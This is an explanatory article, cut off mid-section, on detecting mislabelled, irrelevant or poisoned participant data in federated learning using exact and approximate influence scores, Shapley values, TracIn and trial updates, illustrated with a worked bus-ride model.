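# Filtering corrupted or malicious data in federated learning with approximate influence scores

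## What is filtered in federated learning, and what does influence measure?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or participant, trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns the altered copy to a central server, which merges the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Their motivating example was mobile phones, where the photos people take and the words they type make good training data but are too private to collect.

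The server never receives the participants' records, so it cannot check them. A hospital may have mislabelled its scans, a phone may hold pictures unrelated to the task, and a participant may be trying to sabotage the model. The server can still observe how a contribution affects the model. Influence measures this effect as the reduction in the model's error on fresh data when a participant's data are included in training.

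### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server sends the current model to the participants, or to a random fraction of them if there are many. Each participant trains the model on its own data by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are), and sends the new parameters back. The server averages them, giving a participant with n_k of the n examples the weight n_k/n, and uses the average as the model for the next round.

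A model with one parameter shows the arithmetic. The parameter, w, is the predicted length of a bus ride in minutes. The loss on a ride of length y is (w − y)², and the server starts from w = 10. Three participants hold records of rides. Each takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25, which for this loss moves w halfway to the mean length of its own rides.

| Participant | Rides held | Mean length (minutes) | Value of w returned |
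|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 18 | 14 |
| B | 200 | 21 | 15.5 |
| C | 100 | 40 | 25 |

The server computes (100 × 14 + 200 × 15.5 + 100 × 25) / 400 = 17.5 and sends that out for the next round. Further rounds bring w to 25, the mean of all 400 rides.

The server receives the returned values and the counts, which it needs for the weights, but not the rides themselves. Some systems hide even the individual returned values through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their sum. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server can inspect individual updates only where no such mechanism is in place. Any filter that scores updates at the server therefore works only in systems without one.

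Keeping the records local also protects privacy less than it seems to. Anyone who knows the learning rate can work back from A's 14 to the mean of 18. McMahan and colleagues describe a worse case, where the update to a simple model based on word counts can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Yet the same update can reveal very little about data quality. C's 25 stands out, but a faulty clock, honest rush-hour records, or a lie would explain it equally well.

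Here, a batch is the set of training points that one participant offers for evaluation, though machine-learning papers also use the word for the handful of examples behind a single gradient step. *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning* (Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings, 2022) proposes a filter called "lazy influence", in which participants vote on one another's batches. In the paper's experiments, each participant trains on one batch of 100 points, so rejecting a batch excludes all of that participant's data.

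### Wrong labels, irrelevant data, poison and false updates

The simplest fault is a wrong label, such as a picture of a dog labeled "cat". Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020) call this closed-set noise in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, because the true class is one the model is trained to recognize. Rokvic and colleagues simulate it by choosing 30% of the batches and assigning random labels to 90% of the points in each. Random errors contain no consistent pattern for the model to learn, so a batch full of them should raise the loss on fresh data, and a filter based on that loss has a fair chance of catching it.

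It is less clear how much harm such batches do. Rokvic and colleagues report that a digit-recognition model became practically unusable with only 5–10% of participants corrupted. But the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its classification of attacks that an attacker who relies on wrong labels may need a large percentage of them to degrade a whole model.

Irrelevant data are a different problem. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, Tuor and colleagues call an elephant labelled "dog" open-set noise, because its true class lies outside the task. Their subtler example is a printed "7" in a collection meant for handwritten digits, which is correctly labelled and might be valuable for some other model. Relevance depends on the task, so a check for statistical oddities in the data alone can miss it, whereas a test on examples from the task addresses it. Tuor and colleagues assume honest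 participants and expect the same device to hold both useful and useless examples. A filter that accepts or rejects whole batches would therefore discard good examples along with the bad.

Poisoned data are corrupted deliberately. Some attackers want to ruin the model for everyone, which they can do by flipping labels. Others want the model to make one particular mistake. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan et al., 2019) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars so that the model learns to call anything with the mark a bird. The model stays as accurate as before on ordinary pictures, so the loss on an ordinary test set hardly changes, and influence on that loss gives little warning.

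An attacker can also falsify the update without changing the data. Participant C could skip training and return w = 1000, which would raise the average to about 261. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, because bad data also produce a bad update. The paper conjectures that manipulating the update directly is the stronger attack, though no proof was known when it was written. A data filter evaluates a batch by its effect on a model, so a participant can evade it by submitting an honest model for evaluation and a false one for averaging. The usual defence is an averaging rule that resists outliers, such as the median. The median of 14, 15.5 and 1000 is 15.5, and it stays there if C sends any other value above 15.5.

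Biased, noisy and adversarial data also harm centrally trained models, as Rokvic (2025) found in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning*. But a central trainer can inspect the data. If a bug inverts the pixels of every image on a participant's device, an engineer with access to the images would spot it in seconds, whereas the server of a federation has no direct way to detect it.

### Influence as a difference in test loss

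Exact influence compares two complete trainings. Train the model on everybody's data and measure its loss on a test set, meaning data kept out of training. Then leave one batch out, train again from the start, and measure again:

influence of a batch = test loss without the batch − test loss with it

A positive value means that the batch helps, a negative one that it harms.

Suppose the test set for the bus model has two rides, of 19 and 23 minutes. With all three participants in training, w settles at 25 and the test loss is (6² + 2²)/2 = 20. Without C, w settles at 20, the mean of the other 300 rides, and the test loss is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. C's influence is 5 − 20 = −15, so a filter that drops harmful batches would drop C's batch. If we leave out B instead, w settles at 29 and the test loss is 68, so B's influence is 68 − 20 = +48.

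A batch's influence depends as much on the test set as on the batch itself. If we add a third test ride, a 40-minute one from the rush hour, and leave C's records unchanged, the test loss is about 136.7 without C and 88.3 with it, so C's influence becomes +48.3.

Richardson, Rokvic and colleagues (2020), in *Privately computing influence in regression models*, define a single data point's influence on a test set in this way. They warn that the separate influences of points in a batch tend to overstate the batch's total contribution, because the points are partly redundant.

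The later paper by Rokvic and colleagues defines exact influence differently, as the lowest average training loss the model can reach on the old data minus the lowest it can reach on the old data and the new point together. The two definitions can disagree. If a training set has two rides, 10 and 30 minutes long, the best w is 20 and the average training loss is 100. Adding a third ride of 20 minutes leaves w at 20, so no predictions change and the ride's influence on any test set is zero. But the average training loss drops to 66.7, so the later paper's formula gives the ride an influence of +33.3. That formula gives a point a high score for being easy to fit, whereas a filter should measure how the point affects predictions on other data. The voting scheme in the same paper does measure loss on testers' held-out data, so the definition by Richardson and colleagues is the one to keep.

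### Averaging over coalitions

A weakness of leaving one batch out is that the batch's score depends on which other batches are included. In the bus example, on the original two-ride test set, A's influence is +24.1 with C in the federation, because A's short rides counteract the effect of C's long ones on the model. Without C, A's influence is −1.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, deals with this by averaging a participant's contribution over every possible group of the other participants. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied it to training data in *What is your data worth?* For each group, including the empty one, the method trains one model with the participant and one without, and records the difference in performance. It then averages the differences within each group size, and averages those results across sizes. Wei, Tong and colleagues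 (2025) give an example with three participants in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*. The first adds 0.40 to the performance score on its own, 0.10 when it joins the second, 0.30 when it joins the third, and 0.06 when it joins both. Its Shapley value is (0.40 + (0.10 + 0.30)/2 + 0.06)/3 = 0.22. Leave-one-out would count only the last difference, 0.06.

The averaging helps in practice. When Ghorbani and Zou searched three datasets for mislabelled points, starting from the lowest scores, the Shapley value found them earliest, while leave-one-out did about as well as random inspection for two of the three models. However, they scored single points, and removing one point from a large training set barely changes a model. Removing a corrupted batch of 100 should have a clearer effect.

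Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both impractical to compute directly. With 100 participants, leave-one-out takes 101 complete trainings, one with everybody and one without each participant. The Shapley value takes 2^100, roughly 10^30. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) call exact computation of the Shapley value intractable above 20 participants; 20 already require about a million models. They add that methods that sample coalitions still need thousands of compute-intensive evaluations.

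Even 101 trainings are too many for most federations, because each one needs the other clients' devices again. McMahan and colleagues expected a phone to take part only while charging and on wi-fi, and in only a few rounds a day. The standard Shapley value also ignores the order in which data sources enter training, and *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) points out that this makes it a poor fit for a process that runs round by round. Practical filters therefore estimate influence without retraining, either from the gradients and curvature of the loss or by briefly training on the batch as a trial.

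### Participants whose data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same source. A participant's batch would then look like a random sample of all participants' data. Real batches are usually non-IID. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and a clinic sees the patients of its own district.

Experimenters usually start from a public dataset and have to create the differences between participants' data themselves. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws each participant's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, Dir(αp), which is a probability distribution over lists of proportions. Here p is the overall mix of classes, and α sets how closely participants follow it. Every participant has the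 mix p when α is very large, and each holds a single class as α approaches zero.

They divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 participants with 500 images each. In one setting, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% when the data was most skewed across participants, compared with 86% for central training. They did not change any labels, so skew alone can do damage that looks like corruption.

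Rokvic and colleagues use α = 0.1 for their non-IID tests, but the resulting skew also depends on how α is used to divide the data. Under the method of Hsu and colleagues, with α = 0.1 and ten equally common classes, two random examples from the same participant share a class with a probability of about 92%. If each class has its own parameter of 0.1 instead, the probability is 55%. For IID data it is 10%. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) divides the examples of each class among the participants, which leaves some participants with far more data than others.

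Skew makes filtering harder because honest batches can look unusual. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that contributes cases of rare disease. Its updates lie far from the average, so defences that treat outliers as attackers suppress them. Influence depends on test loss, not distance from the average, so in principle a filter based on it can keep the hospital's updates, but only if the test set also contains rare cases.

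### Recall, precision and F1

A filter can miss corrupted batches or reject clean ones. Recall is the share of corrupted batches that it rejects, and precision is the share of rejected batches that are corrupted. For example, if 30 of 100 batches are corrupted, the proportion Rokvic and colleagues use, a filter might reject 40 batches, 27 of them corrupted. Recall is then 27/30, or 90%, and precision is 27/40, or 67.5%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.77 here.

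High recall alone does not make a filter good, since a filter that rejects everything has 100% recall but only 30% precision and an F1 of 0.46. Precision also depends on how common corruption is. If the filter in the example kept its error rates but faced 10 corrupted batches instead of 30, its precision would drop to about 35%, and most of the participants it rejected would be honest.

Rokvic and colleagues prioritize recall because, they argue, accepting one mislabelled batch can hurt the model much more than rejecting one good batch. This is reasonable when good batches are interchangeable, but much less so when the rejected batch is the only one with cases of a rare disease.

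## Can the classical influence formula be used when the data stay with their owners?

In the 1970s, statisticians worked out how to estimate the effect of deleting one observation without refitting the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted their tool, the influence function, to modern machine learning. The formula combines the gradient of the loss on the test data, the gradient of the loss on a training point, and the Hessian of the training loss, which is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves.

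No single party in a federation can compute every term in the influence formula. Whoever holds the test set can compute the test gradient, and the owner of a training point can compute its gradient, but the Hessian depends on everyone's records. Researchers have found ways to divide the work, though these require more communication and weaken privacy. It is less certain that the resulting scores are accurate, especially for neural networks.

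### Deriving the formula

Let θ be the model's parameters, R(θ) the average loss on n training points, and θ̂ the parameters that minimise R(θ). If one training point z gets extra weight ε, training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Setting ε to −1/n removes the point.

The extra weight moves the minimum by some amount Δ. The gradient of R is zero at θ̂, so after a small move it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The extra term contributes ε∇L(z), the gradient on the point multiplied by its weight. At the new minimum the two must cancel, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z). This is a Newton step, a jump to the lowest point of a quadratic approximation to the loss. With ε = −1/n, deleting the point shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying the shift by the test gradient gives the change in test loss:

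influence of z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

As before, a positive value means the point helps. The inverse Hessian gives more weight to a point that pulls the model in a direction the other data barely constrain. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

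The score of a batch is the sum of the scores of its points. In the bus example, training on all 400 rides gives w = 25. The Hessian is 2, the gradient on the two test rides is 8, and the gradients of C's 100 rides add up to −3,000. The formula gives (1/400) × 8 × (1/2) × (−3,000) = −30, whereas C's exact influence was −15. The estimate has the right sign but the wrong size, mainly because the formula extends the slope of the test loss at w = 25 in a straight line, while the real loss flattens out towards w = 21.

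### Cost and assumptions

Forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters and n training examples. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, so it would need nearly 4 trillion operations. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

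Koh and Liang avoid forming or inverting the Hessian H by computing only the vector H⁻¹∇L(test). An iterative solver can find this vector from products of H with trial vectors, and on a single example such a product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Scoring each training point then requires only its gradient and a dot product. This works well on one computer, but in a federation, each product with the full Hessian would require every participant to compute on its own data and send back p numbers. The solver needs many such products.

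The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Regularised logistic regression meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for it. Neural networks meet neither condition, and their Hessian may have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. With damping, the estimates for a small image network of 2,616 parameters still had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining, measured on the 100 most influential training points.

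### A three-party protocol for regression

Richardson and colleagues divide the calculation among a contributor, whose batch is up for judgement, a tester, who holds private test data, and the server. They assume that all three follow the protocol, though each may try to learn the others' data. Scoring a batch takes five steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the contributor and the tester, and the inverse Hessian to the contributor.
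2. The contributor computes the gradient and Hessian on its batch, derives the parameter shift, and sends the shift to the server.
3. The server forwards the shift to the tester.
4. The tester combines the shift with the gradient and Hessian on its test data and returns a single number, the influence. The server passes this on to the contributor.
5. The contributor sends the Hessian of its batch. If the server wants the data, it updates the model and averages the new Hessian into the one it keeps.

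The messages are the same for linear and logistic regression. In linear regression the Hessian depends only on the inputs, so the server's running average stays valid. In logistic regression the Hessian also depends on the predicted probabilities, so Hessians from earlier rounds become outdated as the model changes.

Richardson and colleagues could not use Koh and Liang's formula unaltered, because its scores average zero over the training set. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training points sum to zero. Each score is one of those gradients multiplied by the same inverse Hessian and test gradient, so the scores also sum to zero. Unless every score is exactly zero, some must be negative, and a filter that rejects negative scores would reject those points even if all the data were clean. The true average is normally positive, since more data usually help.

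Their remedy is to keep the next term of each approximation. Removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, which adds H⁻¹H_zH⁻¹∇L(z)/n² to the parameter shift, where H_z is the Hessian on that point alone. A further term accounts for the curvature of the test loss. Applied to whole batches in the bus example, with all three participants in training, the corrections give these values:

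| Participant | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate | Exact influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +14 | +22.3 | +24.1 |
| B | +16 | +33.0 | +48.0 |
| C | −30 | −15.5 | −15.0 |

The correction worked very well for single points in linear regression. On a dataset of red wines with 1,500 training points, it reduced the average error from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, and the average score matched the exact one to four digits. It worked less well in logistic regression. For a model that detects forged banknotes, the average second-order score was 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a true value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the average error was twice that true value. Richardson and colleagues did not corrupt any data in these experiments, so they did not measure recall or precision.

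### Redundant points and small batches

For linear regression, Richardson and colleagues also correct for the overlap between points in a batch, which inflates the sum of their scores. Suppose the server has trained on Q points and the contributor's data follow a different linear relationship. After the server has added x of the contributor's points, the old data's share of the total is Q/(Q + x), and the model's excess error on data like the contributor's is proportional to the square of that share. The error falls more and more slowly, so scores computed at the start of a batch are too high for the later points. For the k-th batch of b points, the server should divide the sum of the scores by

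D = 2(Q + kb)² / [(Q + (k − 1)b)(2Q + (2k − 1)b)]

With Q = 500 and b = 100, D is 1.31 for the first batch and 1.11 for the tenth. With b = 300, D is 1.97 for the first batch. Richardson and colleagues report that simulations with batches of 30, 100 and 300 points supported the formula.

This correction makes payments fairer but does little to improve a filter. D is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of a score, and the derivation assumes that the test data resemble the contributor's batch. Suppose the server has trained only on A and B, so w = 20, and C now offers its 100 rides. Their exact influence is still −15, but their first-order scores add up to about +13, and dividing by D gives about +9. Any one of C's rides would help by moving w slightly towards 21, but all 100 together move it to 25. The second-order terms barely change the scores of single rides, and they describe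 removing data already in the model, so they would need the opposite sign for data not yet added.

The protocol's privacy argument is based on counting equations and unknowns. With d features, the contributor discloses d numbers in the shift, d in the model update and d² in the Hessian, while its n points contain n(d + 1) unknowns. The unknowns outnumber the equations if n > d(d + 2)/(d + 1), or equivalently if there are at least d + 1 points. A batch of 100 could therefore have up to 99 features.

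This guarantee is weak. In linear regression, the Hessian contains the sums of squares and products of the features, so if one feature is a yes-or-no diagnosis coded as 1 or 0, the Hessian reveals exactly how many patients in the batch have it. Richardson and colleagues warn that someone with background knowledge about the data could draw inferences that are very likely correct. The tester discloses much less, only one number per score.

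### Fed-Influence: following a removal through the rounds

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) defines a participant's influence, called Fed-Influence, as the difference between the global model that federated averaging would have produced without that participant and the one it did produce. The server estimates this difference in each round from its value in the previous round. The method does not require training to have reached an optimum.

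The bus example again starts from w = 10. Without C, the first round ends at 15 instead of 17.5, a difference of −2.5. In the second round, leaving C out of the average lowers the result by another 2.5, which Xue and colleagues call the combinatorial influence. But A and B would also have started that round from a model 2.5 lower. Their gradient steps halve this gap, leaving −1.25, which is the sequential influence. The total is −3.75, and over further rounds it approaches −5, the exact difference between training with C and without. In general:

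new difference = M × old difference + (this round's average without the participant − the average with it)

M describes how local training changes a small difference in the starting model. For each of the other participants in the round, the factors (I − ηH) are multiplied together across its local steps, and M is the weighted average of these products. Here I is the identity matrix and η is the learning rate. The recursion uses Hessians but does not invert them.

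Errors also pass through M, so the estimate's accuracy depends on γ, a bound on the factor by which local training can multiply a difference. In the bus example, γ is 0.5, and any error halves with each round. If the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough, γ is below 1 and the total error stays bounded. If the loss is convex but flat in some directions, γ is 1 and the error bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the loss is non-convex or the learning rate is too high, γ exceeds 1 and the error bound grows exponentially. Neural networks are in this last case. In one toy network, the estimate for a single layer reached the order of 10¹¹ by round 200.

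Dropping the sequential influence altogether would stop the explosion. But in a federation that selects 5 of 100 participants each round, the other 95 would score zero for that round. Xue and colleagues therefore treat each layer of the network separately and ignore the interactions between layers. Once multiplying by M makes a layer's estimate larger, the server drops the sequential part for that layer in all later rounds. Only one layer of the toy network needed this.

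The server cannot compute the Hessians itself, so it approximates them with products of gradients. For each local step, a participant uploads the gradients of 50 randomly chosen examples. With two local steps per round, each participant uploads 100 vectors the size of the model in addition to the one that federated averaging requires.

A gradient from a single example can reveal a great deal about that example, although Xue and colleagues write that their method reveals no private data. In logistic regression with a constant term, dividing the gradient for each feature's weight by the gradient for the constant gives the value of that feature, so the server could read off the whole record. The approximation may also reduce accuracy. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, note that products of gradients computed with the observed labels underperform in several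 settings. They instead average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions.

To test the estimates, Xue and colleagues retrained models without individual participants and measured the change in test loss.

| Model | Data | Participants | Correlation with true influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Synthetic, non-IID | 1,000 | 0.986 |
| Image network without activation functions | Handwritten characters, IID | 50 | 0.796 |
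| Image network | Handwritten characters, non-IID | 100 | 0.620 |

The last row is the closest to ordinary practice. A correlation of 0.62 means a straight-line fit on the estimates accounts for about 38% of the variation in true influence. The estimates may be good enough to find the worst participants, but they rank many of the others in the wrong order.

Xue and colleagues also tried filtering, which they call client cleansing. Partway through training, they removed the participants with the lowest scores. For logistic regression, removing 30% of participants at round 700 raised the final accuracy from 53.86% to 55.66%. For the network in the last row, removing 5% at round 1,500 raised it from 76.10% to 76.50%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Removing participants at random gave worse results than removing the lowest scorers, so the scores carry information. But the experiment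 does not show how many corrupted batches such a filter would catch, because nobody had planted any. The server also needs its own test set and cannot use secure aggregation.

### Accuracy for groups of points

The formula is built for small changes to the model, but a filter has to score whole batches of data. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the formula on groups of points, using logistic regression on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups from each dataset, many chosen to be coherent enough to shift the model. Each group held between 0.25% and 25% of the training points, the share one participant would hold in a federation of 4 to 400 equal members.

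The first-order formula ranked the groups well. Its rank correlation with the true effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but its errors in size were often large. It tended to underestimate the effect of helpful groups but not of harmful ones. In the bus example, too, the estimates are too low for A and B, and too large in size for C. A filter that removes the lowest-ranked batches could still work despite such errors, but a payment scheme could not. However, Koh and colleagues constructed counterexamples and concluded that the high correlation is a property of their real datasets and need not hold in general.

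Others have tried to reduce the errors in estimated size. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms for groups, much as Richardson and colleagues did for single points. This improved the correlation for linear models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up a separate Newton step for each removed point, aiming to improve estimates for models with many parameters.

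### Accuracy in deep networks

The evidence for neural networks is much weaker. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation fell from 0.95 in a small network to 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. The correlation also varied with the test image. For LeNet, another small network, it was 0.83 on the highest-loss image and 0.28 on an image with median loss. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

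Part of the problem may be how the formula's estimates are checked. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs (passes through the training data) without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of a single photograph among 1.2 million is hard to detect against changes of that size, and they suggest measuring the influence of groups instead.

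Later work accounts for this noise more fully. The same dataset yields different models depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how data change the whole distribution of outcomes. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of just 50 training examples in this way.

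*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) instead traces most of the mismatch to three causes. Retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained ones. Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained model. Training usually stops before the minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer.

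With those differences set aside, the formula closely approximates the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the model changes if it must do worse on the removed point while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to what they were. When single points were removed from the training set of a ResNet-20 on MNIST, the formula's estimates had a correlation of 0.09 with the results of full retraining and 0.81 with the proximal Bregman response function.

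The alternative is useful for filtering only if it also picks out bad data. Bae and colleagues report that it can identify mislabelled examples. They also found that the error of the straight-line approximation rises sharply as more points are removed, so the good agreement for single points may not hold for a batch of 100.

Koh and Liang had already used the original formula to search for wrong labels. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails and ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, which requires no test set. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first. But a person still had to check each email, because a high score marks a point as unusual, whether or not its label is wrong. In a federation nobody can inspect the data this way, and a hospital with rare cases would also score high.

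Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test questions that only the models trained with those sentences got right. They checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for a question, the share that contained the pattern reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35%. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the question less directly. A method that ignores the Hessian and compares only gradients did worst throughout, which suggests that leaving out the Hessian to save communication would make the scores less reliable.

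The known improvements are hard to use in a federation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recommends averaging over several trained models, which would require running the whole federation several times. Another approach is to differentiate through the entire training run, as Fed-Influence does approximately. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses an exact version and finds that its validity depends on how the model was trained.

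Bae and colleagues' analysis also suggests a simpler option. They observe that the damped formula resembles the effect of taking a limited number of gradient descent steps from the trained model. A participant can take these steps on its own batch with ordinary training code, so nobody has to compute, invert or send a Hessian.

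## Why can a few steps of local training stand in for retraining?

A trial update is a copy of the current model that a participant trains briefly on one batch, only to evaluate that batch. Whoever holds the test set measures the loss of both the current model and the trial copy on it. The batch gets a positive score if the trial copy has the lower loss, so nobody has to retrain a model on everyone's data to score it.

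The score measures the batch's effect on the model over the next few steps, while exact influence measures its effect on the model at the end of a complete training run. Whether the two agree depends on which model the trial starts from and how much the trial changes it.

### One gradient step

Let θ₀ be the current parameters, g_A the gradient of the loss on batch A, and g_T the gradient of the test loss, both at θ₀. One gradient step with step size η, the learning rate, moves the model to θ₀ − ηg_A. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the effect on the test loss:

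fall in test loss ≈ η g_T·g_A − ½η² g_Aᵀ H_T g_A

H_T is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term is the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. It is positive if they point less than 90 degrees apart, in which case a step that lowers the loss on the batch also lowers the test loss, to first order. The second term accounts for curvature. Where the test loss curves upwards, a step lowers it by less than it would if the slope stayed constant. Halving the step size halves the first term but quarters the second, so if the dot product is positive, a small enough step always lowers the test loss.

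For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might have a test loss of ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, and a batch loss of ½(θ − 2.5)², which is lowest at θ = 2.5. At θ = 0 the gradients are −1 and −2.5, and their product is 2.5. With a step size of 0.1, the first term is 0.25 and the curvature term subtracts 0.031, so the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0.281. The batch's minimum is far from the test minimum, but training on the batch still helps because both minima lie in the same direction from zero.

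The approximation is also accurate in a language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) divides the credit for each training step among the examples used in it. On GPT-2, the first-order term alone generally predicted the change in loss over one step with a relative error below 10%, and adding the curvature term brought the error below 4%.

The inverse-Hessian formula uses the same terms, but it multiplies the batch gradient by H⁻¹, whereas a gradient step multiplies it by η. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the two results differ only in scale. Otherwise, the formula predicts larger parameter changes in flatter directions, which a single step doesn't account for. Koh and Liang got misleading scores for handwritten digits when they left out the inverse Hessian, so scores from a single step may also be misleading.

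### TracIn: adding up the steps of a training run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, extended the one-step calculation to a whole training run. Their method, TracIn, credits a training example with the fall in test loss at every step that used it. If each step uses one example, the credits of all examples add up exactly to the total fall in test loss. The first-order version is a sum of dot products:

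TracIn(z, test) = sum of η_t ∇L(test)·∇L(z) over the steps t that used z

Both gradients come from the model at step t. If a step averages over b examples, each example's term is divided by b. In a digit-recognition network with 240,000 parameters, the first-order estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss, across 100 test images.

Replaying every step is impractical, so the practical version of the method uses only a few checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. But the checkpoint version can also score an example that training never used, by estimating what would have happened if the model had taken a training step on it at each checkpoint. A filter needs the same kind of estimate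 when a new participant offers a batch of data.

Garima and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. They ranked the images by influence on their own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% when the inverse-Hessian formula was used. This is good evidence that gradients carry information about label errors, though a person would still have to check the images, as in Koh and Liang's search for mislabelled emails.

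TracIn explains how the loss fell in the actual training run, not what would have happened without a given example. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) point out that removing an example at one step changes the model, and therefore the gradients, at every later step. A plain sum over steps omits these effects. Their corrected formula carries the earlier change forward through the Hessian of each later step, much as Fed-Influence does with its sequential influence.

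A trial update captures how each step affects later steps within the trial, because each step starts where the previous one ended. It also accounts for the curvature of the test loss, since the tester measures the loss directly instead of estimating it from gradients. But the trial doesn't measure how the change will develop once training on the other participants' data resumes.

### Several steps on the same batch

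Suppose the batch loss is quadratic, with Hessian H_A. After the model has moved by d from θ₀, the batch gradient is g_A + H_A d. The next gradient step therefore changes the displacement to (I − ηH_A)d − ηg_A, where I is the identity matrix. Starting from d = 0, k steps produce a geometric series:

θ_k − θ₀ = −η[I + (I − ηH_A) + … + (I − ηH_A)^(k−1)] g_A = −[I − (I − ηH_A)^k] H_A⁻¹ g_A

The participant gets the same result by running ordinary gradient descent, without computing this expression. The first form is defined even if H_A has no inverse.

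With one step, the formula reduces to −ηg_A. If the batch loss has a single minimum and the step size is small enough for gradient descent to converge, the power (I − ηH_A)^k shrinks to zero as k grows. The displacement then approaches −H_A⁻¹g_A, which takes the model to the minimum of the batch's own loss. In the one-parameter example, θ_k = 2.5 × (1 − 0.9^k) from a start at zero:

| Steps on the batch | θ | Test loss | Fall in test loss since the start |
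|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.281 | +0.219 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.0003 | +0.500 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.197 | +0.303 |
| 15 | 1.99 | 0.485 | +0.015 |
| 16 | 2.04 | 0.537 | −0.037 |
| Until convergence | 2.50 | 1.125 | −0.625 |

A filter would accept this batch after any number of steps up to 15 and reject it from the 16th on.

Extra steps also restore part of the inverse Hessian's effect. With a step size of 0.1 again, one step multiplies the gradient by 0.1 in both a steep direction with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0.01. After 100 steps the multipliers are about 1 and 9.5, while an inverse Hessian would give 1 and 100. However, this is the Hessian of the batch alone, and the other participants' data affect the trial only through the starting model.

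### How a trial update compares with retraining

The bus example shows when a short trial matches retraining exactly. Participants A and B have trained the model to w = 20, and C now offers 100 rides with a mean length of 40 minutes. Retraining on all 400 rides would move w to 25, a quarter of the way to C's mean, because C holds a quarter of the rides. C's exact influence, as before, is −15. A trial update of one step moves w towards 40 by a fraction that depends on the learning rate:

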